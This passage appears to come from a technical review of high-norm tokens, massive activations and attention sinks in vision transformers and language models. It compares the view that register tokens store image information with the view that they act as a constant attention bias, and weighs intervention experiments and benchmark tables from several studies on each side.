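The register neurons and the singular vectors could reflect the same structure in the MLP's weights. Each neuron's output vector is a column of the MLP's output matrix. If a few columns are long and point in nearly the same direction, the matrix stretches its inputs most along that direction, so its leading left singular vector lies close to it. Lowering the corresponding singular value would weaken all of those neurons together.

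No one has directly tested whether the register neurons' output vectors align with the predicted direction. Jiang and colleagues studied a Base and a Large model, while Wang and colleagues studied a giant one. A simple check would be to measure the angle between the vectors and the predicted direction in the same model.

The two groups also differ on how quickly the norms rise. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), states that the norms in DINOv2 grow gradually across layers and that the direction of the high-norm tokens changes with depth. Jiang and colleagues found a sudden jump in DINOv2-L. The claim of gradual growth relies on Darcet and colleagues' plots for ViT-g, so each group may be right about the model it describes. Measuring how much each block adds to the high-norm tokens in ViT-g would show whether the rise there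 also starts with one MLP.

### One layer in language models

The evidence that massive activations start suddenly is stronger in language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies one layer in each of ten models where they first appear. It is layer 2 in Phi-3-mini, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for questions, mathematics and free text, across inputs of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

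Within that layer, the normalization before the MLP makes the first token larger than the others, and the MLP then multiplies the difference. With the normalization step removed, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. With the MLP removed instead, they still appeared in the middle layers but faded with depth, which suggests that the layer is the main source but not the only possible one.

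Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently traced the rise to one or two early MLPs. They agree on layer 7 for Qwen3-8B, but for Qwen2.5-7B they list the MLPs of both layers 4 and 5, so "a single layer" is a slight simplification.

They also worked out how the MLP in LLaMA2-7B produces such large values. Many language models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the same input. For the tokens concerned, the two projections are nearly parallel, so the product is close to a square. In a coordinate $k$ with a massive activation, the output is approximately

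$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalized token, $s$ is a trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Doubling the token's component along $s$ quadruples the output. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, which is why they become large together and in fixed proportions.

Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper uses singular vectors to reach a similar result for LLaMA2-7B. In layer 2, the MLP raises the average norm of first tokens from 3.49 to 932.25. Only the MLP's leading right singular vector produces such a large increase, and a token has a much larger component along it when it comes first than when it comes second. Removing that component just before the MLP prevented the high norms, but the model then generated random text.

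Massive activations can rise suddenly without a gated MLP. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different designs, the ordinary GELU version also produced massive activations in one step, with a maximum of 3,369 compared with 3,818 for the gated version. Models with a purely linear layer, or with only attention blocks, built them up gradually and reached less than 700. This fits Jiang and colleagues' results, since a few neurons with aligned outputs can produce a sudden jump in a GELU network.

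### What determines which patches become high-norm?

There is a good explanation for how the first token in a language model becomes high-norm. It can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this map turns the token towards the trigger direction. They argue that full stops and line breaks become high-norm in a similar way, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

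The case of full stops is less settled. When Wang and colleagues removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B, the full stop still had one of the highest norms in the vocabulary. Its embedding may already be close enough to the trigger direction that attention isn't needed.

One-directional attention can't be a general requirement for high-norm tokens, since vision transformers produce them even though every token can attend to every other. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may still be a reason for high-norm tokens in language models, because they found none in BERT and two related models, which also have unrestricted attention. One-directional attention may make the first token an easy target.

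In a vision transformer, the register neurons are active at a patch because the patch's token matches their input directions. Jiang and colleagues did not trace how the token comes to match those directions. They list attention layers and position embeddings as possible contributors that they did not examine.

A patch's attention to itself could also play a part. In the CLIP image that Lu and colleagues examined, the patches that became sinks attended mainly to themselves and to [CLS] shortly beforehand. A patch that attends mostly to itself goes through nearly the same fixed map as a single token would, which may be why Wang and colleagues' one-token approximation works so well.

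A patch in a uniform area could reach the same state by attending to neighbours with nearly the same values as its own. The weighted average would then be close to its own value, as though it had attended only to itself. This would connect the mechanism to Darcet and colleagues' finding that high-norm tokens start out as redundant patches. A simple test of this hypothesis would be to force an ordinary patch to attend only to itself in the layers before the jump and check whether the register neurons become active at that patch.

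Something must limit the number of high-norm tokens, because redundancy alone would turn every patch of a clear sky into one, and usually only a few patches are affected. When Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink, another patch took its place, so the state of one patch depends on the others. MLP neurons process each position separately, so only attention can carry this information between patches.

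Jiang and colleagues' intervention does not show how this limit works, because it sets the register neurons to zero at all other patches. Creating a high-norm token at a chosen patch without zeroing those neurons elsewhere would show whether the usual high-norm tokens still form.

Position may determine which of several similar patches becomes high-norm. The stripes in DINOv2 show that a flaw in how the position embeddings were trained can make some grid positions far more likely to become high-norm. An experiment could swap the position embeddings of two equally plain patches and measure the register neurons' activations. If the high activations moved with the embedding, position would be the deciding factor for that pair.

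The lazy aggregation that Shi and colleagues describe could explain why training favours background patches, and Chen, Lin and Yao's gradient account could explain why training makes the activations at an existing sink so large. Neither identifies the computation in the early layers that makes one patch of sky high-norm but not the patch beside it.

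## Do high-norm tokens store image information or act as a constant bias?

High-norm tokens appear under very different training methods, and suppressing them in a trained model can lower ImageNet accuracy by more than 15 points, so they are evidently useful. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network uses them to store information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues propose that attention uses them to add the same vector for every image.

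Researchers can test the two accounts by replacing the content of these tokens with its average over many images. This should hurt the model if later layers read image information from the tokens, but not if the tokens only supply a constant. On ImageNet classification, CLIP, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders work almost perfectly with the averages. This is good evidence against storage on that task, but stored information may matter little for ImageNet classification.

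### Memory for the whole image

A vision transformer has to combine information from distant parts of an image, but [CLS] is its only token that doesn't correspond to a patch. The model could therefore use the token of a redundant patch to collect information about the scene over several layers, and other tokens could then get this information by attending to that token.

The word "register" reflects this idea, since a processor's registers are small slots that hold values during a calculation. Darcet and colleagues credit Memory Transformers, a 2020 design that improved machine translation, with first adding extra tokens as memory. They argue that vision transformers trained without such tokens learn to use redundant patches as memory instead.

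The high scores on class probes support this account because they show that high-norm tokens contain information from elsewhere in the image. Attention maps of trained registers, which take over the role of the high-norm patches, also support it. In a DINOv2 model, some registers attended to different objects in the scene, although nothing in the training required this. A token that only supplied a constant would not need to attend to particular objects.

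Darcet and colleagues also trained DINOv2 ViT-L/14 models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but ImageNet accuracy improved further with more. It is hard to see why the model would benefit from several registers if a register only held one fixed vector.

Neither observation is decisive. The attention maps come from selected registers, and they show what a register attends to, not whether other tokens use the information it gathers. The gain from extra registers could mean that the model has more room for image information, or that several constants are more useful than one.

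### A fixed term in attention

The bias account starts from the formula for an attention head. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of tokens that attract most of the attention. Sun and colleagues split the output for token $i$ into the part that comes from those tokens and the part that comes from all the others:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} A_{ij}\,v_j + \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{C}} A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

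With a single sink $s$, the second sum has a simple meaning. If the sink were absent, softmax would scale up the remaining weights until they summed to one. Call the result $o_i$, the output that the head would give without the sink. Then

$$\text{output}_i = A_{is}\,v_s + (1 - A_{is})\,o_i.$$

The first term adds the same vector $v_s$ to every token in the image, scaled by a different amount for each token. Sun and colleagues plotted this term in LLaMA2-7B for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The sinks were "Summer" and the first full stop, and together they added nearly the same vector to every token.

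That result alone does not favour a constant, because a stored summary of the input would also reach all the tokens as one shared vector. The important comparison is therefore between inputs. Sun and colleagues made this comparison with four other short texts at layers 3, 15 and 30, and found that the sinks' contribution at a given layer was very similar across texts.

If the sink's key and value never change, the head does not need a token to supply them. It can have its own learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ instead:

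$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\; k']}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row. The brackets add one more key and one more value, which belong to no token. Written out for token $i$, the output is

$$\text{output}_i = p_i\,v' + (1-p_i)\,o_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{D_h})}{\exp(q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{D_h}) + \sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}.$$

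This is an attention bias. It is constant only in that $v'$ is fixed. Its weight $p_i$ depends on the token's query and on how well that query matches the other keys. An ordinary bias, like the constant $c$ in the MLP, would add the same vector to every token without scaling down $o_i$, whereas an attention bias scales down $o_i$ whenever it adds more of $v'$.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model with built-in attention biases still develops massive activations. They trained three versions of the small language model GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each. One was standard, one had a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one had attention biases, a learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ in each head. All three predicted text equally well, but massive activations developed in every version except the one with attention biases. That version's heads gave most of their attention to the added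 key and value, even in the first layer.

Massive activations still developed with two simpler biases. In one, $k'$ and $v'$ were both zero. In the other, each head added a learned $v'$ to its output without including it in the softmax. In this model, the substitute apparently needs both a key that can compete for attention and a value to add.

The experiment shows that attention biases can replace massive activations during training, at least in a small language model, but not that high-norm tokens serve the same purpose in vision transformers.

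### Heads that do nothing

Suppose the sink's value is zero. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{output}_i = (1-p_i)\,o_i,$$

so a head that gives nearly all its attention to the sink adds almost nothing to the token. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argue that extreme activations develop because some heads need this way to leave a token unchanged.

A head that responds to wheels, for example, has little to contribute at a patch of sky. Without a sink, it would add a mixture of irrelevant values there. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* makes a related argument for language models, that sinks and massive activations together prevent attention from mixing tokens too much. A sink reduces mixing through the factor $1-p_i$, which scales down everything that token $i$ receives from ordinary tokens.

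A sink that does nothing is a special case of the bias account, in which the constant it adds is close to zero. This fits only some of the sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in DINOv2's largest model, namely those with very short value vectors, which can carry little image information to other tokens. Sinks with value vectors of ordinary length could be adding either a constant or a summary of the scene, because both would look the same across the tokens of one image.

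Most of OpenCLIP's sinks seem to have short value vectors, since Baxevanakis and colleagues measured short value vectors at its high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report clean value maps, but these are weaker evidence because they are based on similarity between patches. A high-norm token would not stand out in them if its value vector resembled those of the background around it.

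### Replacing the tokens with constants

To see what the interventions test, write the sink's value as

$$v_s = \bar{v} + \delta,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average over many images and $\delta$ is the part specific to the current image. On the bias account, the network needs only $\bar{v}$. On the storage account, it also needs $\delta$. Replacing a token with its average removes $\delta$ and keeps $\bar{v}$.

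The table lists ImageNet results. The CLIP and OpenCLIP figures are for zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the class whose name best matches the image, without training on labelled examples.

| Model | Change | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | Two largest massive activations set to zero | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L | The same two set to their averages | 75.5 | 75.5 |
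| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Register neurons set to zero | 71.3 | 55.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Register neurons set to zero, fixed attention bias added | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, four registers | All registers set to their averages | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, four registers | All registers set to their averages | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, four registers | All registers set to their averages | 86.3 | 86.2 |
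| DINOv2 ViT-g, four registers | All registers set to their averages | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| MAE ViT-B, one extra token | Extra token set to its average | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| MAE ViT-L, one extra token | Extra token set to its average | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| MAE ViT-H, one extra token | Extra token set to its average | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The OpenCLIP results are from Jiang and colleagues and the rest are from Sun and colleagues.

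Setting the activations or neurons to zero lowered the accuracy of both CLIP and OpenCLIP by 15.7 points. These drops show that the models depend on their high-norm tokens, but they could occur whether the tokens store image information or act as a constant bias. When a sink disappears, its attention weight goes to the other tokens. If a head had given 80% of its attention to the sink, the contribution of the other tokens would grow fivefold, and later layers would receive inputs unlike those they had in training. A constant restores the accuracy, and this result better distinguishes the two accounts.

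Language models show the same pattern in a more extreme form. Setting four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Setting four typical activations to zero had no effect.

#### CLIP

In the CLIP experiment, Sun and colleagues changed only two numbers at layer 13, where the massive activations first appear, and ran the rest of the network as usual. All the other coordinates of the affected tokens still varied with the image. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a network could use a constant massive activation to attract attention and the other coordinates to carry a summary of the scene.

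LayerNorm makes this less likely, because it shrinks the small coordinates of a token with a massive activation. But a head's value matrix could have large weights for those coordinates and recover some of what they contain. The experiment shows that the massive activations can be constant, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the token matters.

#### Registers in DINOv2

In the DINOv2 experiment, Sun and colleagues tested the whole token. They averaged each register at every layer over 10,000 ImageNet training images, then ran the model with every register fixed at its average for each layer, so the registers could not carry image-specific information.

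Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, or about 100 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and ViT-B improved slightly. The unchanged result for ViT-g is especially informative because its massive activations occur only in the third register, which receives most of [CLS]'s attention in the last layer. If ViT-g relied on information stored in a register, losing that register's image content would probably lower accuracy.

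The results do not include a control with the registers deleted or set to zero. The unchanged accuracy therefore shows that the registers' image content is unnecessary for this task, but not that their averages are needed. The averages probably are needed in ViT-g, given how much attention the third register receives.

The concern is more serious for the masked autoencoders. These models have one extra token that doesn't represent an image patch, and their classifier uses the average of the patch tokens rather than this token. The MAE ViT-L also has no massive activations. Holding the extra token constant may have no effect because the token does very little, so these results support the bias account less than they appear to in the table.

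#### A fixed bias in OpenCLIP

Jiang and colleagues removed the high-norm tokens altogether. They first moved the register neurons' activity into a test-time register, an untrained extra token outside the image, and averaged this token's key and value in each attention head over 1,000 images. Then they removed this token, set the register neurons to zero at every position and gave each head its averages as $k'$ and $v'$.

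A ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, each with a key and a value of 64 numbers, so the substitute consists of 18,432 numbers that are the same for every image. With this substitute, accuracy returned to 71.3%. The patches no longer had high norms at any layer, and the attention maps were about as clean as with a test-time register.

This is the clearest evidence for the bias account in a vision transformer. An attention bias has no query, so it cannot collect information from the image. The model's weights were unchanged, so it could not have learned to store that information elsewhere. This model's high-norm tokens therefore do not need to carry information about the image for zero-shot ImageNet classification.

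The result may not apply to every model. OpenCLIP is an easy case for the bias account because its high-norm tokens seem to have short value vectors, so they could not pass on much information even if they stored it. A similar experiment on DINOv2-L or ViT-g, where some sinks may have longer value vectors, would be a harder test.

Repeating the OpenCLIP experiment with $v'$ set to zero would also test whether the model's heads need the constant vector or only a way to output zero. If accuracy still returned to 71.3%, they would not need the constant vector.

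### Can one register replace four?

Jiang and colleagues also examined how much of the effect of trained registers comes from their large activations. They used a DINOv2-L model with four registers and measured the combined vector that the registers add to each of the other tokens in the last attention layer. They then replaced all four with one synthetic register, which took the largest-magnitude value among the four in each coordinate.

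The vector from the synthetic register had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 to the original, so about 30% of the original vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the synthetic one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that trained registers may mainly hold large activations but may also do something else.

The difference could come from stored image information or from four different constants. Each trained register has its own key, so a head can weight the four registers differently depending on the query, whereas a single synthetic register has only one key per head. The synthetic register also takes the largest value in each coordinate, so it may not resemble any of the original registers.

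Test-time registers did not show this difference. When Jiang and colleagues divided the activity of the register neurons among five test-time registers, the vector those registers added had a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the one from a single test-time register. The original network learned to work with high-norm tokens that all point in nearly the same direction, so it has little use for several registers. A network trained with four registers can learn to give each a different role.

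A better comparison would keep all four registers and fix each at its average. The similarity between the resulting vector and the original would measure only the effect of image-specific content. Sun and colleagues made this replacement and found that it barely affected ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy does not show how much the vectors changed.

### Do registers add information to [CLS]?

Users normally discard the registers at the output and keep [CLS] and the patch tokens. If the registers held image information that these tokens lacked, a classifier that also used the registers should be more accurate.

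Baxevanakis and colleagues trained two linear ImageNet classifiers for each of the Small, Base and Large DINOv2 models with four registers. One used [CLS] joined to the average patch token, and the other also used all four registers. Adding the registers did not improve classification.

Registers can still contain information about the class. In a DINOv2 model with one register, Darcet and colleagues could identify the type of aircraft in a photo with 71.1% accuracy from the register alone, compared with 85.2% from [CLS] and 14.5% from an ordinary patch. Most or all of the information in the register could have been a copy of what was in [CLS].

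The registers could still store image information even if their final output only duplicates what is in [CLS]. [CLS] could draw on the registers in earlier layers and, by the last layer, may already contain all the useful information from them. Giving the registers to a classifier as well would then add nothing. The result is a good reason to discard the registers for classification, but it is weak evidence about what they did in earlier layers.

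Fixing the registers at their averages in every layer avoids this problem because [CLS] then cannot read image information from them. But [CLS] could still get that information directly from the patches, so the experiment cannot rule out that registers store useful information that the model normally uses but does not need.

### Why ImageNet is a weak test of storage

The experiments above that replace tokens in vision transformers with constants all measure ImageNet classification. When probes were trained to predict the class from ViT-g tokens, high-norm tokens did only slightly better than normal ones on ImageNet, but far better on Aircraft and Cars. If the network uses image information from high-norm tokens, replacing them might have a clearer effect when the task is to tell similar aircraft apart than when it is to tell an aircraft from a dog.

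Dense tasks such as segmentation are another important gap. A plain blue patch could be sky, water or a painted wall. Information about the scene would help to tell these apart, and the patch token could get it from a high-norm token or a register. If the register held only an average, segmentation of such patches might get worse while the ImageNet score stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues evaluated segmentation and depth estimation with a test-time register instead of the fixed bias. A test-time register is still a token with its own query, so it can collect information from the image and pass it on. Good results with it are therefore compatible with high-norm tokens either storing image information or acting as a constant bias.

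The averaging experiment could be repeated on Aircraft, Cars and ADE20k, using averages computed on other images from the same dataset. Averages from ImageNet photos might not suit a dataset that consists entirely of cars. Accuracy could then drop because the constant was wrong for the dataset, even if the model did not need separate information about each image.

Image size also matters because segmentation often uses larger images, which have more patches and therefore more keys that share attention with the register. Averages from small images could give the register too much or too little weight. If accuracy still fell with averages from the same dataset and image size, that would be direct evidence that other tokens use image-specific information from the registers.

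## What changes when a model is trained with register tokens?

To train a vision transformer with registers, researchers add a few learned vectors to the sequence of tokens just after the patch embedding. With $R$ registers and $N$ patches, the input to the first layer is

$$[\,\text{CLS},\; r_1, \dots, r_R,\; x_1, \dots, x_N\,].$$

The registers start from the same vectors $r_1, \dots, r_R$ for every image, and each layer processes them exactly like the other tokens. The model discards them at the output, during both training and inference, and keeps only [CLS] and the patch tokens.

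No loss acts on a register's output, so training can shape a register only through what other tokens read from it by attention. Once the last attention block has used a register's keys and values, further changes to that register can't affect the other tokens. [CLS] also starts as a learned vector, but in most models a loss does act on its output.

Memory Transformers used the same mechanism for text in 2020. Darcet and colleagues also cite a 2022 method that added memory tokens to a vision transformer only during fine-tuning, and those tokens transferred poorly between tasks. Darcet and colleagues trained their own models with the tokens from the start.

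Registers add little computation and few parameters. Four registers lengthen a sequence of 257 tokens by 1.6%, and Darcet and colleagues report that they increase computation by less than 2%. Sixteen registers increase it by as much as 6%. In a ViT-L, four registers account for 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 of the 307 million parameters.

### Where do the high norms go?

Darcet and colleagues trained a DeiT-III ViT-B, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-L, each with and without registers. With registers, none of the three had high-norm patches at the output. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, all the high norms were in the registers. However, Bach and colleagues found that registers only partly solved the problem in DeiT-III-S.

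The registers' norms clustered around a few distinct values, whereas the norms of the old high-norm patches had been spread out. Darcet and colleagues don't explain this. Each register may end up with nearly the same large activations in every image, and so nearly the same norm.

A register also takes over the information that a high-norm patch contained. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a linear probe that identifies the type of aircraft in a photo from a single token.

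| Registers | [CLS] | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 | 15.5 | 73.3 | |
| 1 | 85.2 | 14.5 | None left | 71.1 |

Training with registers barely changes the ordinary patches. A probe predicts their position with 66.3% accuracy in a model without registers and 65.8% in a model with four, and the pixel reconstruction error is 15.9 and 16.0, respectively. Registers therefore seem to restore local information in the few high-norm patches without adding any to the rest.

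Attention sinks do not disappear when a model is trained with registers. Fesser and colleagues point out that a register is still a position in the sequence and can itself attract concentrated attention, so registers may only move the sink.

### Classification, dense tasks and LOST

The next table gives the 2023 results of linear models trained on frozen features. Each cell shows the score without registers, then with them. Lower scores are better for depth estimation on NYUd.

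| Model | ImageNet (%) | ADE20k segmentation | NYUd depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 |

Only DINOv2 improved on all three tasks. DeiT-III hardly changed, and OpenCLIP improved only on depth estimation. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.9% to 60.1%. Since each figure comes from one training run, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little.

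The effect on LOST, the method that finds objects by comparing patches, was much larger. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct box.

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 / 27.1 | 13.1 / 32.7 | 10.7 / 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 / 37.1 | 44.3 / 42.0 | 31.0 / 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 / 55.4 | 40.2 / 60.0 | 26.9 / 42.0 |

With register tokens, DeiT-III's LOST score more than doubled on every dataset, but its segmentation and depth scores did not change. A segmentation score averages over all pixels of a category, so errors at 2% of the patches have little effect. In LOST, a single bad seed can spoil the result for the whole image.

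OpenCLIP got worse on all three datasets, by up to 3 points. Its value vectors were already smooth, which explains why it didn't improve, but not why it got worse. For this comparison, Darcet and colleagues manually added a constant to the dot products between patches because the models' features differ in scale. The constant shifts the threshold at which LOST links two patches.

### How many registers?

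Across DINOv2 ViT-L/14 models with 0 to 16 registers, the first register brought most of the benefit on segmentation and depth estimation. Adding registers seemed to help these dense tasks only up to a certain number, while ImageNet accuracy kept rising. Darcet and colleagues chose four registers for all their other experiments.

Four has since become the usual number of registers, but the evidence for it is rather thin. The original comparison covered one size of one model family. *DINOv3* uses four in a model with 7 billion parameters and explains that further tests would have cost too much. *ViT-5* (2026), which updates the standard vision transformer with newer components, uses four at every model size.

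### A reproduction with public DINOv2 models

Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of the published DINOv2 models, using the classifiers released with them. DINOv2 was the only family they studied that had public versions with registers.

| Model | Without registers (%) | With four registers (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
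| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

Accuracy is slightly higher with registers at every model size, which confirms the claim that registers do no harm to classification. It is less clear that registers cause the improvement, because the Small model gains more than the giant one even though the Small and Base models have no separate group of high-norm tokens at the output for registers to remove.

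Perhaps extra tokens help in some other way. But the two models in each row come from separate training runs, which can differ in more than the registers. For example, the official DINOv2 model without registers comes from code that caused stripes of high-norm tokens when it resized position embeddings. Darcet and colleagues corrected that code for the models with and without registers in their own comparison, but a comparison of public models may mix the effects of the correction and the registers. Finding the cause of half-point gains would require several runs per size that differ only in the registers and the random seed.

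### What do registers attend to?

Darcet and colleagues showed selected images in which individual registers attended to separate objects. They also averaged the last-layer attention maps of a DINOv2 model's four registers over a random subset of ImageNet-22k. On average, one register focused on the borders of the image, another focused slightly more on the upper part, and the other two attended more to the centre. Each register's average map covered a large area, like that of [CLS], while an ordinary patch's was much more concentrated.

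The averages show only a loose preference for regions. Most ImageNet-22k photos have one object in the middle, so a register would produce a central blob whether it followed the object or always attended to the centre.

*Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a sharper division between registers in models that generate images directly as pixels. Probes were least accurate on the registers with the highest norms, and these registers' attention maps had no meaningful pattern. Registers with moderate norms contained varied information about the image, beyond its class, and attended to distinct regions.

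Both accounts of high-norm tokens may therefore be partly right. A model with several registers could use one as a constant sink and the others to collect information. In DINOv2's ViT-g, only the third register has massive activations, which fits the idea of a single sink. In a model without registers, a high-norm patch may have to serve both functions. However, diffusion models are trained on a very different task, and nobody has sorted DINOv2's registers by norm and probed each group in the same way.

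### Registers as outputs

Some recent models no longer discard the registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from several images, adds registers to each image and uses them to exchange information between images. The registers then represent the whole image sequence, and the model keeps them for other tasks. They were designed for this role, so their usefulness doesn't show what registers do in DINOv2.

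Drexlin and colleagues tested the registers of unmodified DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. They trained decoders to reconstruct the original image, either from all the patch tokens or from those tokens and four registers. They scored the reconstructions by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. Adding the registers reduced the FID from 0.521 to 0.472 for DINOv2 and from 0.467 to 0.442 for DINOv3.

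Much of the benefit concerned colour. A linear model that predicted an image's average colour from the average patch token explained 73.5% of the variance, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. Drexlin and colleagues attributed 43% of the reduction in pixel error for DINOv2 to average colour and 57% to variation across the image. A decoder that received only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout.

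They also swapped registers between unrelated images while keeping the patch tokens fixed. In 19 of 20 swaps, the brightness of the reconstruction moved towards that of the other image. This shows that the decoder uses the registers' content, which varies from image to image.

This does not settle whether DINOv2 itself uses this information, since the decoder learned its own way of reading the registers. But it could explain why Sun and colleagues found no difference in ImageNet accuracy when they fixed the registers at their averages, even if the registers normally hold image-specific content. Brightness and colour cast help to reconstruct a photo of a dog but help little in naming the breed. The aircraft probe shows that at least one register holds more than these two properties.

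### Registers in a 7-billion-parameter model

*DINOv3* compared registers with two other countermeasures in 7-billion-parameter models, each trained for 150,000 iterations. Sun and colleagues had tried versions of both in GPT-2, using an attention bias and a learned value added outside the softmax.

| Countermeasure | ImageNet (%) | ADE20k segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 |
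| Attention bias | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Value added outside the softmax | 86.3 | 52.2 |

Registers removed the high-norm patches. Some remained with the attention bias, which is evidence against the idea that these tokens supply only a constant, because the bias already supplied one. The value outside the softmax raised patch norms in general, so none stood out clearly.

*DINOv3* describes registers as the best option, but this holds only for ImageNet. On segmentation, where removing bad patches should help most, the model with no countermeasure scored highest. The differences are slight and the runs were short.

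Registers do not solve a problem that appeared with longer training. ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation performance began to decline after about 200,000 iterations, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it eventually fell below its early level. The norms of the patch tokens stayed stable throughout, but their directions changed. The tokens became more similar to [CLS], and each patch came to resemble many unrelated patches. The test of countermeasures ended before this decline began, so it cannot show which of them would work best in longer training.

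The remedy in *DINOv3*, Gram anchoring, compares the model with an earlier version of itself whose patch tokens were still good. Let $X_S$ contain the current patch tokens of an image, one per row and each scaled to length one, and let $X_G$ contain those of the earlier version. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2.$$

Each entry of $X_S X_S^{\top}$ is the cosine similarity between two patches, and the loss sums the squared differences over all pairs. The tokens can change as long as the similarities between them stay the same. Although this loss was introduced only after a million iterations, performance on dense tasks improved markedly within the next 10,000.

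Registers also did not remove another kind of large value: a few coordinates that became very large in every patch of every image and grew with depth and training time. These coordinates resemble the outlier feature that Sun and colleagues found in a masked autoencoder. Removing them from the finished model changed little, but suppressing them during training lowered performance.

### Why do patches still lose their local content?

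The drift towards [CLS] is expected if background patches come to represent the whole scene, a shortcut that Shi and colleagues call lazy aggregation. They argue that registers treat a symptom of this shortcut. The long DINOv3 run supports part of their argument by showing that patch tokens can take on global content without having high norms.

*Beyond Classification* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the shortcut in a much simplified network, with one layer of linear attention, an average over all tokens and a linear classifier. Patches on the object determine the label but vary a great deal. Background patches say nothing about the label but are nearly identical across images:

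$$x_b \sim \mathcal{N}(c,\, \sigma_{bg}^2 I), \qquad \sigma_{bg} \to 0.$$

Gradient descent learns from noisy samples. According to the argument, which compares the strength of the training signal with that noise, using background patches as registers is a stable solution that training reaches easily.

Under these assumptions, training should favor a real register even more than a background patch, because the register starts out identical in every image. That would help explain why networks switch to registers so readily. But the simplified network has no softmax or MLP, so it cannot account for the high norms, and it assumes from the start that the background is uniform.

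### Does [CLS] still depend on the patches?

People often read the attention map of [CLS] as a picture of where the model found its information. Lappe and Giese (2025) tested whether this is justified in DINOv2 models with registers. In the last attention block, the output for [CLS] is the sum of a part from the patches and a part from the registers:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j.$$

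The attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. On photos from the COCO dataset, [CLS] attended mostly to patches in the Small and Base models, but more to registers in the Large and giant models. In the giant model, the share varied widely between images, and for some images almost none of the attention went to patches.

Lappe and Giese then computed each part separately and checked whether images that were close together in the full output were also close together in that part. In the Small and Base models, the patch part matched the full output almost perfectly. In the giant model, it no longer matched well, and the register part was closer to the full output. For one photo with a clean attention map, the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output was −0.0092, so the map showed a contribution unrelated to the full output.

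A classification result from Baxevanakis and colleagues is consistent with this. They replaced [CLS] with the four registers in a classifier that also used the average patch token. Accuracy fell from 85.07% to 83.44% in the Base model, but only from 86.62% to 86.58% in the Large model.

Lappe and Giese believe that the registers pass on information about the image, even though the highest-norm register in the giant model has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. They note that a few huge coordinates dominate this figure, and that the key and value matrices can ignore those coordinates. Such a high similarity still allows the register to vary between images, because it corresponds to an angle of 2.7 degrees. In a vector ten times the usual length, that is a difference of about half the length of an ordinary token.

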